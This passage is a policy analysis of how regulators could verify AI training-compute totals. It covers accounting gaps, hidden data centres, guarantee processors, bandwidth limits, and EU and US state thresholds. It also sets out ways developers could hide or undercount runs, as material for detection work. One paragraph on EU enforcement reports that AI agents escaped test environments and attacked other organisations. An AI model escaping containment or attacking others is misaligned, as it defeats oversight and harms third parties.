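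The unexplained hours are 4.2% of the total, or about what 417 chips would provide if they worked in secret all month. At the usual 40% utilisation, they could supply

300,000 × 1.42 × 10^18 ≈ 4.3 × 10^23 FLOP

If the gap stayed the same every month and the developer used all of it to train one hidden model, the model would reach the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP after about 23 months. The developer could save the model at the end of each month and resume training the next, so checking each month separately would never reveal a violation. The verifier has to add up the unexplained hours across months.

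### How large a gap to tolerate

A gap that is harmless at one site may be serious across several. If an owner has ten such sites, each with the same 4.2% gap, the unexplained hours could supply 10^25 FLOP in about ten weeks. An inspector who saw only one site would find nothing unusual. The accounts therefore have to cover everything an owner controls, including chips it rents from other companies.

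The tolerated gap also has to be set with the training threshold in mind. The share of a year's chip-hours that would be enough for a hidden run is

share = threshold ÷ (chips × 8,760 hours × 1.42 × 10^18)

| H100s under one owner | Gap that could supply 10^25 FLOP in a year | Gap that could supply 10^26 FLOP in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 8% | 80% |
| 100,000 | 0.8% | 8% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.08% | 0.8% |

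A uniform tolerance of 1% would be strict for the smallest owner in the table and far too loose for the largest, which could hide a 10^26 FLOP run within that margin. The largest developers would need the most precise accounts, and they would need more precision as they buy more chips. If the threshold stays at 10^25 FLOP, measurement error alone will eventually exceed the tolerable gap.

A developer could also combine small violations, for example by doing 6 × 10^24 FLOP in the unexplained hours of its declared sites and another 5 × 10^24 at a hidden one. Baker and colleagues suggest a buffer, such as setting the limit for each check at half the overall limit. This would halve the percentages in the table.

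A faulty meter or a lost log could also cause an excessive gap, so the gap alone doesn't prove a violation. Baker and colleagues propose that the verifier first ask for an explanation, then investigate the site more closely, and in extreme cases demand that the owner switch off its chips during the investigation. They also consider partial penalties, because a developer might otherwise commit a series of ambiguous violations that added up to a serious one. A national law could go further and presume that unexplained hours above the limit were undeclared training unless the owner showed otherwise, much as the November 2026 export rule treats missing customer information.

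### Converting declared work into chip-hours

The owner declares models and data, while the verifier measures capacity in chip-hours, so the verifier needs a way to convert one into the other. This is difficult because utilisation can range from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the workload, the hardware and the software. Baker and colleagues describe three imprecise methods for doing so.

The simplest method assumes that the developer worked efficiently:

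chip-hours explained = declared FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per chip-hour × assumed utilisation)

If the verifier assumes 40% utilisation, the 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP run from the first section accounts for 4.4 million chip-hours. If the developer actually reached 50%, the run took only 3.5 million, and the other 900,000 were available for something else. The verifier should therefore assume high utilisation, although this can leave some of an honest developer's chip-hours unexplained. Meta reported 6.4 million chip-hours for Llama 3 70B, a run of about this size, so an assumed 50% would have left 2.9 million unexplained even if Meta had hidden nothing.

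To reduce such false alarms, the verifier could help developers work more efficiently, perhaps with compensation. But few companies would welcome a regulator's engineers into their training software. A less intrusive option would be for developers to log restarts and idle periods, and for the verifier to check the logs against power readings.

The verifier could instead estimate the number of operations from the electricity the chips used, but the energy used per operation varies with factors such as temperature, clock speed and number format. Chips also often repeat some calculations during training because storing the results would take too much memory. By the formula in the first section, repeating every prediction step raises the total from six operations per parameter and token to eight. A developer that claimed to do this but didn't could use a quarter of its declared operations for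 a hidden run.

The remaining method compares each chip's power use over time with the pattern expected from the declared workload. Scher and Thiergart suggest letting an inspector read the code once while recording power and network activity. The inspector could later compare new readings with that baseline and would need to reread the code only if the readings differed.

The power sensor that Gargiulo and Kulp tested in 2026 could usually tell training from inference on a single chip. This is a step towards compute accounting, which also has to distinguish declared training runs from undeclared ones. A developer might also complete a workload in fewer chip-hours while imitating its normal power pattern, and nobody has established how practical that would be.

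### Six layers of evidence

Baker and colleagues group the possible evidence into six layers. Ideally, each layer would cover all the necessary checks by itself, so an evader would have to defeat all six.

| Layer | Evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chip | Signed records of what the chip computed | Current features may be hackable, and fixing them may require new chips |
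| Network taps | Samples of the data that chips exchange | Nobody has a complete method for identifying a workload from them |
| Physical sensors | Power and similar readings, combined with re-running | The estimates are imprecise |
| Whistleblowers | Reports from employees | A small, loyal team may stay silent |
| Interviews | Contradictions between employees' accounts | Employees may lie convincingly |
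| National intelligence | Spying and intercepted communications | Other countries may be unable to check the evidence |

The layers that rely on people need the least preparation. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, Meta listed 529 to Llama 3, and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 to Gemini. A secret project could use fewer people, but it would still need engineers, managers and data-centre staff. Baker and colleagues propose that developers regularly send relevant employees to an office that the verifier controls. If all visits were the same length, the employer couldn't tell who had reported something. These layers will weaken if AI systems take over more of the engineering and fewer people know about each run.

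### Monitoring from outside the chip

A network tap is a device that copies some of the data passing through a cable. Taps between individual chips would reveal the most, but those connections carry terabytes a second through proprietary hardware that manufacturers would have to redesign. Connections between servers are slower and easier to modify, but taps there would miss the data that the chips inside each server (usually eight) send to each other.

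Even server taps would produce too much data to keep. The 10,000-chip site has 1,250 servers, and at 100 gigabytes a second per server, the taps would capture 125 terabytes every second. A random sample of one millionth would still take up about 11 terabytes a day.

Interpreting the sample is harder. The verifier has to work out whether the chips ran the declared program and nothing else, and Baker and colleagues list this as an open research problem. If the chips encrypt their traffic, the owner must also share the keys or turn encryption off.

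The verifier could check declared workloads on a trusted cluster, the sealed group of machines in Shavit's scheme. The verifier would supply the machines and protect them from tampering, while the developer would control the surrounding room, including every cable and person leaving it. Neither side would have to trust the other with control of both the machines and the room.

Visits to the data centre would support these measurements. Inspectors could count chips, look for hidden power cables and unmetered generators, and install cameras that show whether anyone has moved equipment. They could also examine the building during construction to rule out secret rooms, as nuclear inspectors do.

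Power monitoring is most precise with a sensor on every chip, but covering all data-centre chips this way would take millions of sensors. One sensor per rack would be much cheaper but would have a larger margin of error.

### A guarantee processor beside each chip

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes placing a small computer, called a guarantee processor, next to each AI chip or group of chips. The processor and the chip share a sealed enclosure, and all data and instructions to or from the chip pass through the processor. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency commissioned the work.

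The processor signs statements about the chip's work, and these serve as workload receipts. Processors in different enclosures can exchange and combine them. A developer could then prove that training a model took fewer FLOP than a given threshold without revealing the exact number. It could also prove that nobody had ever trained a model above that threshold on a given set of chips.

If someone opens the enclosure, it erases the private key, so the processor can no longer sign receipts. The enclosure could also destroy the chip by blowing tiny fuses inside it. These protections have to withstand governments with large budgets, which is much harder than stopping an ordinary thief.

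Receipts can show that no undeclared training run took place only if the owner can't discard incriminating ones. Baker and colleagues suggest two safeguards for similar receipts signed by the AI chip itself, and a guarantee processor could use both. Secure memory could count the receipts, so if the counter showed 412 and the owner produced 410, the verifier would know that two were missing. Each receipt could also record how many chip-hours the workload took, and the total would have to match the time the chip was switched on.

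The verifier would still need to know that the receipts described the work correctly. For example, a developer could disguise model weights as ordinary data, and no software yet detects this reliably. Even correct receipts provide no evidence about chips without a guarantee processor.

Most chips in use today are in that position. Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Adding a processor and an enclosure to existing servers would be much cheaper. Petrie and colleagues suggest that early versions could use a modified network card as the guarantee processor and rely on locks, seals and cameras for physical security. Those measures might be enough for a national regulator that can visit often, but a rival state would have more time and money to defeat them.

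### Limits on traffic between groups of chips

A developer could also show that its chips could not have taken part in a large training run. Scher and Thiergart propose dividing a data centre into groups of, for example, 128 chips, with fast connections within each group and very slow connections between groups.

The method relies on a large difference between training and inference. When groups train one model, they must combine their gradients after every step. For a model with 70 billion parameters at two bytes each, every group must send at least 140 gigabytes per step. If the 18-day run in the first section used 16 million tokens per step, each step would take about 1.7 seconds, and each group would have to send more than 80 gigabytes a second.

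A group of GPUs that uses the same model to answer questions sends and receives only text. At 40% utilisation, 128 H100s could process about 360,000 tokens a second, or roughly 1.5 megabytes a second at four bytes per token.

A bandwidth limit of 10 megabytes a second would be ample for text, but a single exchange of gradients would take nearly four hours. At that rate, a run of more than 900,000 steps would take centuries. A single group of 128 H100s could still train a model alone, but it would need about six years to reach 10^25 FLOP.

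A bandwidth limit is an attractive way to prove that no undeclared training run took place, because the verifier needs no access to code and doesn't have to estimate utilisation. Inspectors can check the cables, and cameras can show that nobody changes them. But the limit would also restrict lawful work. Images and video need far more bandwidth than text, and loading a new 70-billion-parameter model into a group would take almost four hours.

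Progress in training across distant sites weakens the argument. If groups synchronised only every 38 minutes, as the INTELLECT-1 machines did, sending 140 gigabytes each time would require an average of about 61 megabytes a second, less than a thousandth of the rate for ordinary training. If the developer also compressed the data to a tenth of its size, the required rate would fall to about 6 megabytes a second, which is below the limit.

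The verifier could lower the limit to 2 megabytes a second, but that would leave little spare capacity even for text. Scher and Thiergart acknowledge that advances in distributed training may make the method ineffective. A regulator that used the method would have to review the limit regularly and be prepared to abandon the method.

### Hidden data centres

Complete accounts for every declared site would still leave out chips at an undeclared one, which could be small. About 800 H100s, slightly more than the November 2026 export threshold, could perform 10^25 FLOP in a year, and satellites would probably miss them. If the chips were split among eight buildings, those in each would draw only about 125 kilowatts before cooling.

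For this reason, Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips instead of searching for buildings. They think a search might be effective if only data centres with more than 50,000 AI chips mattered. But they warn that verifiers may have to monitor sites with hundreds or a few thousand chips, because distributed training lets small sites work together.

A register would track each chip from the factory until its destruction, and inspectors would check random chips against it. If 800 of the 3.36 million chips that Epoch AI assigns to smaller and unknown owners were at a hidden site, a random sample of about 12,600 would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them. Inspecting that many chips is feasible, and location checks could reduce the number. But the hidden chips would first have to be in the register, and registering chips sold years ago would depend on their owners coming forward.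 Some missing chips would also turn out to have been scrapped or lost.

Hiding a site also creates witnesses. Baker and colleagues give the example of an underwater data centre. Satellites could not detect it, but only a few companies have experience building one, and an employee at one of them could report the project.

### Development time and readiness

In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart estimated how feasible each method was and how long it would take to develop.

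| Method | Feasibility | Development time |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors counting chips | High | Under 1 year |
| Register of what each chip is used for | High | Under 1 year |
| Limits on traffic between groups of chips | High | Under 1 year |
| Comparing power and network readings with an inspected baseline | High | Under 2 years |
| Re-running parts of declared workloads | Medium | 1 to 5 years |
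| Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees | Medium | 2 to 5 years |

They thought one version of the guarantee processor, placed beside existing chips, could be ready for use in less than two years. Such estimates assume funding, which has been small. Baker and colleagues counted $4.1 million in grants for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees in 2024 and expected another $2 million to $10 million for a wider group of hardware methods in 2025. At $30,000 a chip, $2 million would buy fewer than 70 H100s.

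Baker and colleagues also found that most of the technical problems they identified had received little or no attention by early 2025. Some components have had practical tests. In a pilot that the UK AI Security Institute ran with Anthropic and OpenMined, a privacy software non-profit, secure hardware kept a safety evaluation confidential. In April 2025, however, Petrie and colleagues reported that this kind of protection did not yet work across several AI chips at once, which a large training run would require.

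Governments could begin sooner if they accepted more intrusive inspections. An inspector who can read all the code on a cluster doesn't need a guarantee processor to find out what the cluster is doing. National regulators also have an easier task than rival states because they may be able to trust the chip's manufacturer. They could then estimate how much computing took place from the activity counters already built into chips, without separate sensors.

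### Secrecy and control of the keys

Full accounts would contain a developer's most valuable secrets, including model weights, training data and code. A trusted cluster would protect these by releasing only a pass or fail result, but a fail would give an honest developer little help in finding the mistake. Releasing more detail would help the developer correct errors, but it would also make the secrets easier to steal.

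Checking declared inference raises a separate privacy problem, because the verifier can't reproduce an answer unless someone has kept the user's question. Baker and colleagues suggest that the provider send the verifier only hashes of the questions. The verifier would choose some at random, and the provider would store the matching questions for perhaps a few days. They estimate that storage would add about 0.01% or less to the cost of running the model. Users would still have to accept that a company might keep a medical or legal question it had promised to delete.

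With guarantee processors, the most sensitive secret is the key that approves software updates, because whoever holds it can change what the receipts record. The hardware designer normally holds this key. A government that distrusted the designer would want to cancel the original key and require several parties to approve updates. Petrie and colleagues would let the participants decide who approves updates, from the chip's owner alone to a group of states.

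They also describe a version in which a chip stops working unless it installs an approved update, for example every three months. This would keep security software current, but it would also let the key holders shut down data centres, with the same dangers as Foster's proposal for chips that need a licence to run. A processor that only signs receipts carries less risk, since a mistake would lead to an investigation rather than a shutdown. Even the stricter version could not permanently bind a country that makes its own AI chips, because it could start making chips without guarantee processors.

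## Training-compute thresholds in European and US state law

Legislators in Europe and the United States have already imposed duties on developers based on training compute, but without the compute accounts described in the previous section. They mostly rely on developers to add up their own operations and recognise when a model has crossed the threshold. The European Union asks developers for the total and can impose large fines. California, New York and Illinois set a threshold ten times the EU's, and only Illinois requires outside audits.

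### Europe's presumption of systemic risk

The EU's AI Act has special rules for general-purpose AI models, which can perform many kinds of tasks and underlie products such as chatbots. If training a model took more than 10^25 FLOP, the Act presumes that it is as capable as the most advanced models and that it poses "systemic risk", a risk of large-scale harm to, for example, public health or security. The developer must then evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

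The developer can contest the presumption. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), it has to show, for example with benchmark results, that the model is not among the most advanced. It can't rely on its safety measures to avoid the classification, and the extra duties apply while the Commission considers the case. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its abilities or impact are equivalent.

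A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. Because companies reserve chips for large training runs well in advance, the Commission expects an estimate before the main run begins. The notification gives the total training compute to two significant figures and explains how it was calculated. If the estimate is below 10^25, the developer does not have to notify the Commission, but it must keep monitoring the total for as long as it develops or sells the model.

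If a developer doesn't notify the Commission, the Commission can't tell from that alone whether the model is below the threshold or the developer undercounted its training compute. If the Commission discovers an undercount, it can designate the model and fine the developer for failing to notify. The extra duties apply from the moment the model crossed the threshold, even if the Commission learns of it years later.

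### What developers have to count

As a general rule, developers must count all computation that contributes to a model's abilities. The guidelines give examples of what this includes.

| Computation | Does it count? |
|---|---|
| The main training run and the developer's later fine-tuning | Yes |
| Generating private synthetic data, including data the developer discards | Yes |
| Training another model whose weights become part of this one | Yes |
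| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Safety tests and other evaluations | No |
| Failed experiments whose results the developer discards | No |
| Training a "parent" model whose outputs help to teach this one | No |
| Repeating calculations to save memory | No |

The last exclusion makes reported compute harder to check against hardware records. Repeating every prediction step raises the operations per parameter per token from six to eight (see the section on compute accounting). A developer whose chips performed 1.2 × 10^25 operations in this way could correctly report 9 × 10^24, and an inspector who knew only the hardware total would wrongly suspect an undercount.

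The European Commission counts every operation equally, whatever the number format, while export controls use Total Processing Performance (TPP), which gives more weight to operations on numbers with more bits. The same cluster can therefore look larger or smaller under the two systems depending on the number format, and a regulator can't convert a TPP figure into training compute without knowing which format the developer used.

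With the permitted error of 30%, a developer that reports 9 × 10^24 FLOP could have a true total of 1.17 × 10^25, which is above the 10^25 threshold. The same is true of any estimate between about 7.7 × 10^24 and 10^25, but the duty to notify depends on the estimate itself, not the top of its margin of error. The Commission could ask developers with estimates in this range to check their total with a second method.

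Different rules apply when another company modifies the model. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains that the modifier normally takes on a provider's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP, the threshold would be 3 × 10^24 FLOP. A customer that used 2 × 10^24 FLOP for further training would stay below that threshold, even though the combined total would be 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP.

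### The documents behind the estimate

Every developer of a general-purpose model must prepare technical documentation and give it on request to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. An annex to the Act lists what the documentation must include, such as the model's architecture and number of parameters, a description of the training data, the computation used, the training time and the energy consumed.

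These figures can be partly cross-checked. The declared FLOP should roughly match an estimate from the number of parameters and the amount of data. Energy use could be another check, but if the developer doesn't know it, the Act allows an estimate based on the computing resources used. The energy figure would then repeat any error in the compute figure.

WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) advises developers to keep these documents consistent with their copyright policy and their public summary of training data. An inspector can check them for contradictions. If the data summary mentions large amounts of synthetic text, for instance, the inspector should ask about the computation that produced it.

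The EU AI Act exempts developers from preparing technical documentation for models released under a free and open-source licence, provided the models do not pose systemic risk. A developer that undercounts an open model's training compute could therefore avoid both the notification and the documentation that might reveal the mistake. Anyone could still count the parameters in the published weights, but not the tokens used to train them.

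### The Commission's powers since August 2026

The duties for new models began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models that were already on the market into compliance. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), the AI Office is responsible for general-purpose models and national authorities for most other AI systems.

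The AI Office can now demand information, test a model and require a developer to reduce risks. It can also restrict a model's sale or have the model withdrawn from the EU market. Fines can reach 3% of global annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

The European Commission calls technical dialogues with developers "a first tool of choice" in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, and reserves its formal powers for cases where these informal talks are not enough. Such talks may produce better information from cooperative companies, but a developer that has decided to hide a training run has little reason to disclose it voluntarily.

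The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in August 2026. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August, which must be too late, because Borak (2026) had already reported the requests on 26 August in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*.

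The requests were titled "Simple request for information", but developers of general-purpose models risk a fine if they ignore one or give misleading answers. According to Mondaq, one set covered safety, security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published training-data summaries or joined the informal talks. The Commission did not name the recipients.

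Public accounts of these requests mention no demand for chip-hour logs or other evidence of a compute total. Mätzler, whose firm represents AI developers in the EU, says the AI Office expects companies to have checked whether they meet the criteria for systemic risk, a check that would include estimating their training compute. The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) reports that the questions mostly concerned safety and copyright.

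In October the Commission sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic after their AI agents broke out of test environments and attacked other organisations. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission later asked for more detail, including how the companies had changed their safety practices. On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed people who expected formal proceedings that month or in January. A spokesperson said the Commission had so far only requested information and was assessing the replies.

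Those cases may also test how the Act applies before a model is released. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said the rules would not apply during testing unless the model got out and affected the EU market. If so, a developer could train a model far above 10^25 FLOP for internal use and dispute whether the Commission can investigate it. The guidelines call for notification before training finishes, but they do not bind developers.

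The AI Office also has limited staff for this work. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* reports that 40 work on AI safety. They have to read documents, evaluate models and respond to incidents, so they can examine only a few training-compute totals in depth. The office has opened a whistleblower channel, which could help them find the doubtful ones.

### A model declared at 9 × 10^24 FLOP

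Suppose a developer trains a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. The usual formula gives 9 × 10^24 FLOP, so the developer does not notify the Commission.

One trillion of those tokens are synthetic text, which another model of the same size wrote. The developer kept only one token in ten, so it generated ten trillion. At about two operations per parameter for each token, this took

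2 × (100 × 10^9) × (10 × 10^12) = 2 × 10^24 FLOP

The synthetic text is private, so the discarded tokens count too. The correct total is 1.1 × 10^25, and the developer should have notified the Commission. The error is within 30% of the reported figure, but that margin allows for imprecise estimates and does not let a developer omit a whole category of computation.

The AI Office could try to find the missing 2 × 10^24 FLOP in several records.

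| Record | Where it comes from | Could it expose the undercount? |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate and written assumptions | Developer | Only if they show that the developer left out synthetic data |
| Technical documentation | Developer | It supports the 9 × 10^24, though the data description might mention synthetic text |
| Evaluation of the finished model | AI Office | No, because it tests abilities and not training history |
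| Cloud invoices | Cloud company | They would show more chip-hours than expected |
| Electricity readings | Data centre or power company | They would show more energy than expected |
| Logs of individual jobs | Developer or cloud company | Yes, if they are complete and say what each job did |

On H100s at 40% utilisation, the declared run would take about 6.3 million chip-hours and the full total about 7.7 million. The extra 1.4 million should appear on the cloud company's invoices. But the developer could say that its chips averaged 33% utilisation and that all 7.7 million hours went into the declared run. Utilisation of 33% would be ordinary, since the Llama 3 figures in the first section imply about 28%.

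Electricity readings have the same weakness. At 1.25 kilowatts per chip before cooling, the two totals come to about 7.9 and 9.7 gigawatt-hours. The difference is large enough to prompt an investigation, but inefficient training could explain it too. Only the job logs would distinguish text generation from training, and the AI Office would want to compare them with the invoices in case the developer had relabelled or removed some jobs.

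The AI Office could ask for all these records, because the Act lets it request any information it needs to assess compliance. But it sends such requests to the model's developer, so a developer under suspicion would normally be the one supplying the cloud company's records. Getting them directly from the cloud company would be better. Mondaq notes that the office can inspect premises and interview people when it investigates certain AI systems, but Mondaq does not list the same powers for general-purpose models.

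The logs may also be gone by the time the AI Office asks for them. A developer based outside the EU needs a representative there, who must keep the technical documentation for ten years after the model's release, but not every job log or invoice. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) describes draft rules under which any of six investigative steps would restart the five-year time limit for fines, up to a maximum of ten years. The Commission might therefore still have time to impose a fine after the best evidence has disappeared.

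A deliberate undercount would be harder to detect than this omission, because the developer could understate the number of training tokens and adjust the documentation to match. Re-running parts of the training could test the reported number if the developer had kept the checkpoints and data order, but the Act doesn't specifically require it to keep either.

The model could also cross the threshold later. With a correct starting total of 9 × 10^24 FLOP, the developer could use another 10^24 FLOP, or about 700,000 chip-hours, for fine-tuning before reaching it. Repeated updates to a successful product might exhaust that margin. A running total for each model, with the chip-hours of every update, would let the developer, and later an inspector, see when the model crosses the threshold.

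In November 2026, signatories of an open letter to EU leaders, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, argued that the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations, according to Uuk. They asked the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about compute use and evaluation results. The AI Office could start with a standard log that records compute for pre-training, synthetic data and fine-tuning separately, and ask cloud companies to confirm the chip-hours.

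### California, New York and Illinois

The US state laws cover fewer models and ask for less information about compute.

| Law | Threshold | Start | Independent audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 operations | January 2026 | Not required |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10^26 operations | January 2027 | Not required |
| Illinois's SB 315 | 10^26 operations | Audits from 2028 | Every year |

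The 9 × 10^24 model would fall far below all three thresholds. A model just under the US threshold would raise the same problems on a larger scale, because omitting a fifth of the total would leave out about 14 million chip-hours.

SB 53 counts compute from both the original training and the developer's later fine-tuning toward its threshold. Its strictest requirements apply to developers whose annual revenue, combined with that of their affiliates, is above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks, and a report when they release a new frontier model. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from using their models internally. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent danger to life.

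California's law uses a training-compute threshold to determine who has to report, but developers don't have to state a model's training compute in any of the required documents, so the state has no figure to check. If a developer wrongly concluded that its model was below 10^26 operations, it could omit the report, and the state would need a whistleblower or another source to learn of the model.

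New York amended the RAISE Act in 2026 to bring it closer to California's law. Developers have 72 hours to report a safety incident, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee them. Registration gives that office a list of the developers that accept they are covered, but the state still has difficulty finding covered developers that do not register.

California's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. New York's is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a company with annual revenue of $500 million, a $1 million penalty is 0.2% of revenue, compared with the EU's maximum of 3%. A large developer may worry more about public embarrassment than about the fine.

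The state laws also do little to preserve evidence of a training run's size. When a California developer redacts sensitive information from a published document, it must keep the unredacted version for five years, and New York imposes a similar duty. But the unredacted version need not contain chip-hours or the number of training tokens, so keeping it would not help an investigator recalculate the run's total compute.

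### What Illinois's audits could add

A developer can publish a safety framework and report that it follows the framework, but outsiders can't see whether it ran the promised tests or ignored bad results. Illinois's annual audits could fill part of this gap, since an independent auditor could compare the public claims with internal records and interview the people who did the work.

On the same visit, the auditor could check training compute by asking for a list of large jobs, comparing it with cloud invoices, and recalculating the FLOP for a few models. In the earlier example, someone who read the job logs would see the text-generation jobs and ask why the developer had left them out. This would take much less work than auditing every chip-hour, because the auditor could skip jobs too small to affect the total.

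An audit that only examines whether the developer followed its own safety framework would not check the training-compute total. Illinois would need auditors to examine models the developer says are below the threshold as well as those it declares. A company that has declared no frontier model might never be audited, so the audits would be most useful for finding undeclared models at developers that have already declared one.

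A training run can finish in weeks, so an annual auditor depends on logs that the developer has kept. If the developer chooses and pays the auditor, it can also favour a firm that asks few questions, the same weakness as in the "friendly" audit alleged in the Super Micro case. The state could reduce the risk of a lenient auditor by approving auditors and reviewing a sample of their work.

### The federal reporting duty that ended in 2025

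Executive Order 14110 would have given the US government information about a training run from both the developer and the owner of the computing cluster. Developers planning or conducting a run above 10^26 operations had to report their training activities, how they protected the model's weights, and the results of safety tests. The threshold was 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Owners of large computing clusters had to report each cluster's location and total computing power.

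Any cluster large enough to be reported could complete a run of 10^26 operations within weeks, so if its owner and customers declared no large runs, officials could have asked what it was doing. Comparing hardware reports with declared runs would have been a rough check, since smaller clusters could also complete such a run over a longer period, but neither the state laws nor the AI Act requires a corresponding hardware report.

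The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president require information from industry for national defence. In September 2024, BIS proposed collecting the reports every quarter. It had not finished the rule when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, so the reporting duty ended before the government had a regular system for comparing the two sets of figures.

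### The White House accord

In September 2026, President Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on what the administration calls super intelligence. Its commitments, which include internal controls and an external auditor, are worded much like regulation, but they create no legal duty. A signatory that refused to show its auditor the job logs would break its promise, but no court could use the accord to compel it to comply.

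California's law requires a large developer to follow the safety framework it publishes, and a materially false statement about doing so can lead to a penalty. The accord contains a similar promise, but without legal force. It sets no penalty for the same false statement, though other laws might still apply.

Like other voluntary measures, the accord could take effect sooner than legislation, since Illinois's required audits do not begin until 2028. If the auditors published their methods and findings, legislators could later adopt the parts that worked. But a company that wanted to hide an undercount could choose a narrower audit or leave the accord.

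### Whether training compute is a useful proxy for risk

Critics object that even an exact count of training compute measures the wrong thing, because better algorithms keep lowering the compute required for a given ability. If that amount halved each year, an ability that required 10^25 FLOP in 2024 would require 2.5 × 10^24 in 2026, which is below the European threshold. The European Commission itself calls training compute "an imperfect proxy" when explaining the lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP it uses to identify general-purpose models.

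Some of the EU's counting rules widen the gap. A developer can train a small model on the answers of a much larger one, a method called distillation. The computation that trained the larger model does not count towards the smaller one's total. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP could therefore gain abilities from one trained with 10^26 FLOP without triggering the presumption.

The European and state thresholds share another gap, which Ansari's example in the section on cloud providers illustrated. None of them counts the computation a model uses after training to serve users. Counting it would require a different kind of rule, because the amount depends on how much people use the model.

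The threshold can also cover too many models. Some in the industry have asked the EU to raise it from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP, because the current threshold now covers models well behind the most advanced. Developers of these weaker models would have to carry out risk assessments and answer questions about abilities that many other models already have.

Defenders reply that the threshold works as a first filter. A developer can estimate training compute before there is a model to test. The calculation takes little work, and the threshold spares most small companies from further checks. Regulators can then use evaluations to decide which of the remaining models need close attention.

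This is a good defence of the European threshold because the Act lets the Commission correct the filter. The Commission can designate a smaller model with equivalent abilities, release a larger one from the extra duties, and change the threshold without new legislation. The defence is weaker for California, where a dangerous model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations remains outside the law. From 2027 the state's Department of Technology will recommend updates to the definitions each year, but they will take effect only if legislators adopt them.

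A filter should also miss few of the models it is meant to catch, which favours a low threshold. If the Commission wrongly includes a model, the developer can submit evidence and ask for it to be removed, but a model wrongly left out might not be examined until something goes wrong. Raising the threshold to 10^26 would let the AI Office's 40 safety staff concentrate on fewer models, but they would have to find dangerous models below the threshold without notifications from developers.

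## Required meters outside AI: power-plant emissions and nuclear material

Training-compute laws rely largely on totals that developers calculate themselves. Regulators of power stations and nuclear plants, who have enforced rules about quantities for decades, make operators install meters, let outsiders test them and report the readings.

### Hourly readings and annual allowances

Burning coal releases sulphur dioxide, which causes acid rain. In 1990 the US Congress capped total emissions from most large fossil-fuel power plants and created tradable allowances, each covering one ton. Under this Acid Rain Program, a plant can choose how much to emit as long as it holds an allowance for every ton, so enforcement depends on measuring emissions accurately.

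The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets out the process in a cost statement, EPA's *Acid Rain Program under Title IV of the Clean Air Act Amendments*. The rules apply to each generating unit, such as a boiler or gas turbine. On a typical coal unit, sensors in the chimney measure the concentration of sulphur dioxide and the flow of gas, which together give

hourly emissions = concentration × gas flow

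Software records the result every hour, and the plant sends the data to EPA electronically every quarter. EPA's reporting software runs more than 1,000 checks before the plant submits the data, and a named representative of the owners must certify the figures. The plant also carries out daily, quarterly and annual quality checks, depending on the type of monitor. It usually hires an outside company for the annual accuracy test. If the plant replaces or moves a sensor, it must have the monitor recertified.

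Most units burn gas or oil, and these may calculate their sulphur dioxide emissions from the amount of fuel they burn and its sulphur content. Europe's AI rules offer a similar choice of estimating compute from the hardware or from the model. Power-plant units with very low emissions can use standard factors instead of meters, which spares small operators most of the expense.

EPA compares each plant's emissions with its allowances once a year, according to the agency's *Program Compliance and Market Activity* (2023). A plant that exceeds its allowances must pay a penalty, which the 1990 law set at $2,000 per excess ton, adjusted for inflation. It must also give up allowances later to cover the excess. EPA doesn't have to prove intent or negotiate over how serious the breach was.

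### What a broken meter costs

The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 75.30 General provisions* (2013) requires a power plant's owner to supply substitute data for any hour when a unit is burning fuel but has no valid reading, for example because a sensor is faulty.

The substitute values become less favourable to the plant as gaps get longer or more frequent. For a short, rare gap, the plant uses the average of the valid hours before and after it (EPA, 2021). For long or frequent gaps, it may have to report the highest concentration or flow the unit could produce, even if the unit was running at half power.

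Suppose a unit normally emits one ton an hour and could emit at most four. If its meter fails for 200 hours and the harshest rule applies, the plant must report 800 tons instead of about 200. It needs 600 extra allowances and would owe $1.2 million at the original penalty rate without them, so repairing the meter quickly is much cheaper.

Under this rule, an operator could still cheat by switching off a sensor during one unusually dirty hour and reporting the average of two cleaner ones, but doing this often would lead to harsher substitute values. EPA's data suggest that operators keep their meters working, since plants had valid measurements for 99.4% of operating hours between 2015 and 2019. About two-fifths of the substituted hours received values from the harshest group, so EPA does apply the strict part of the rule.

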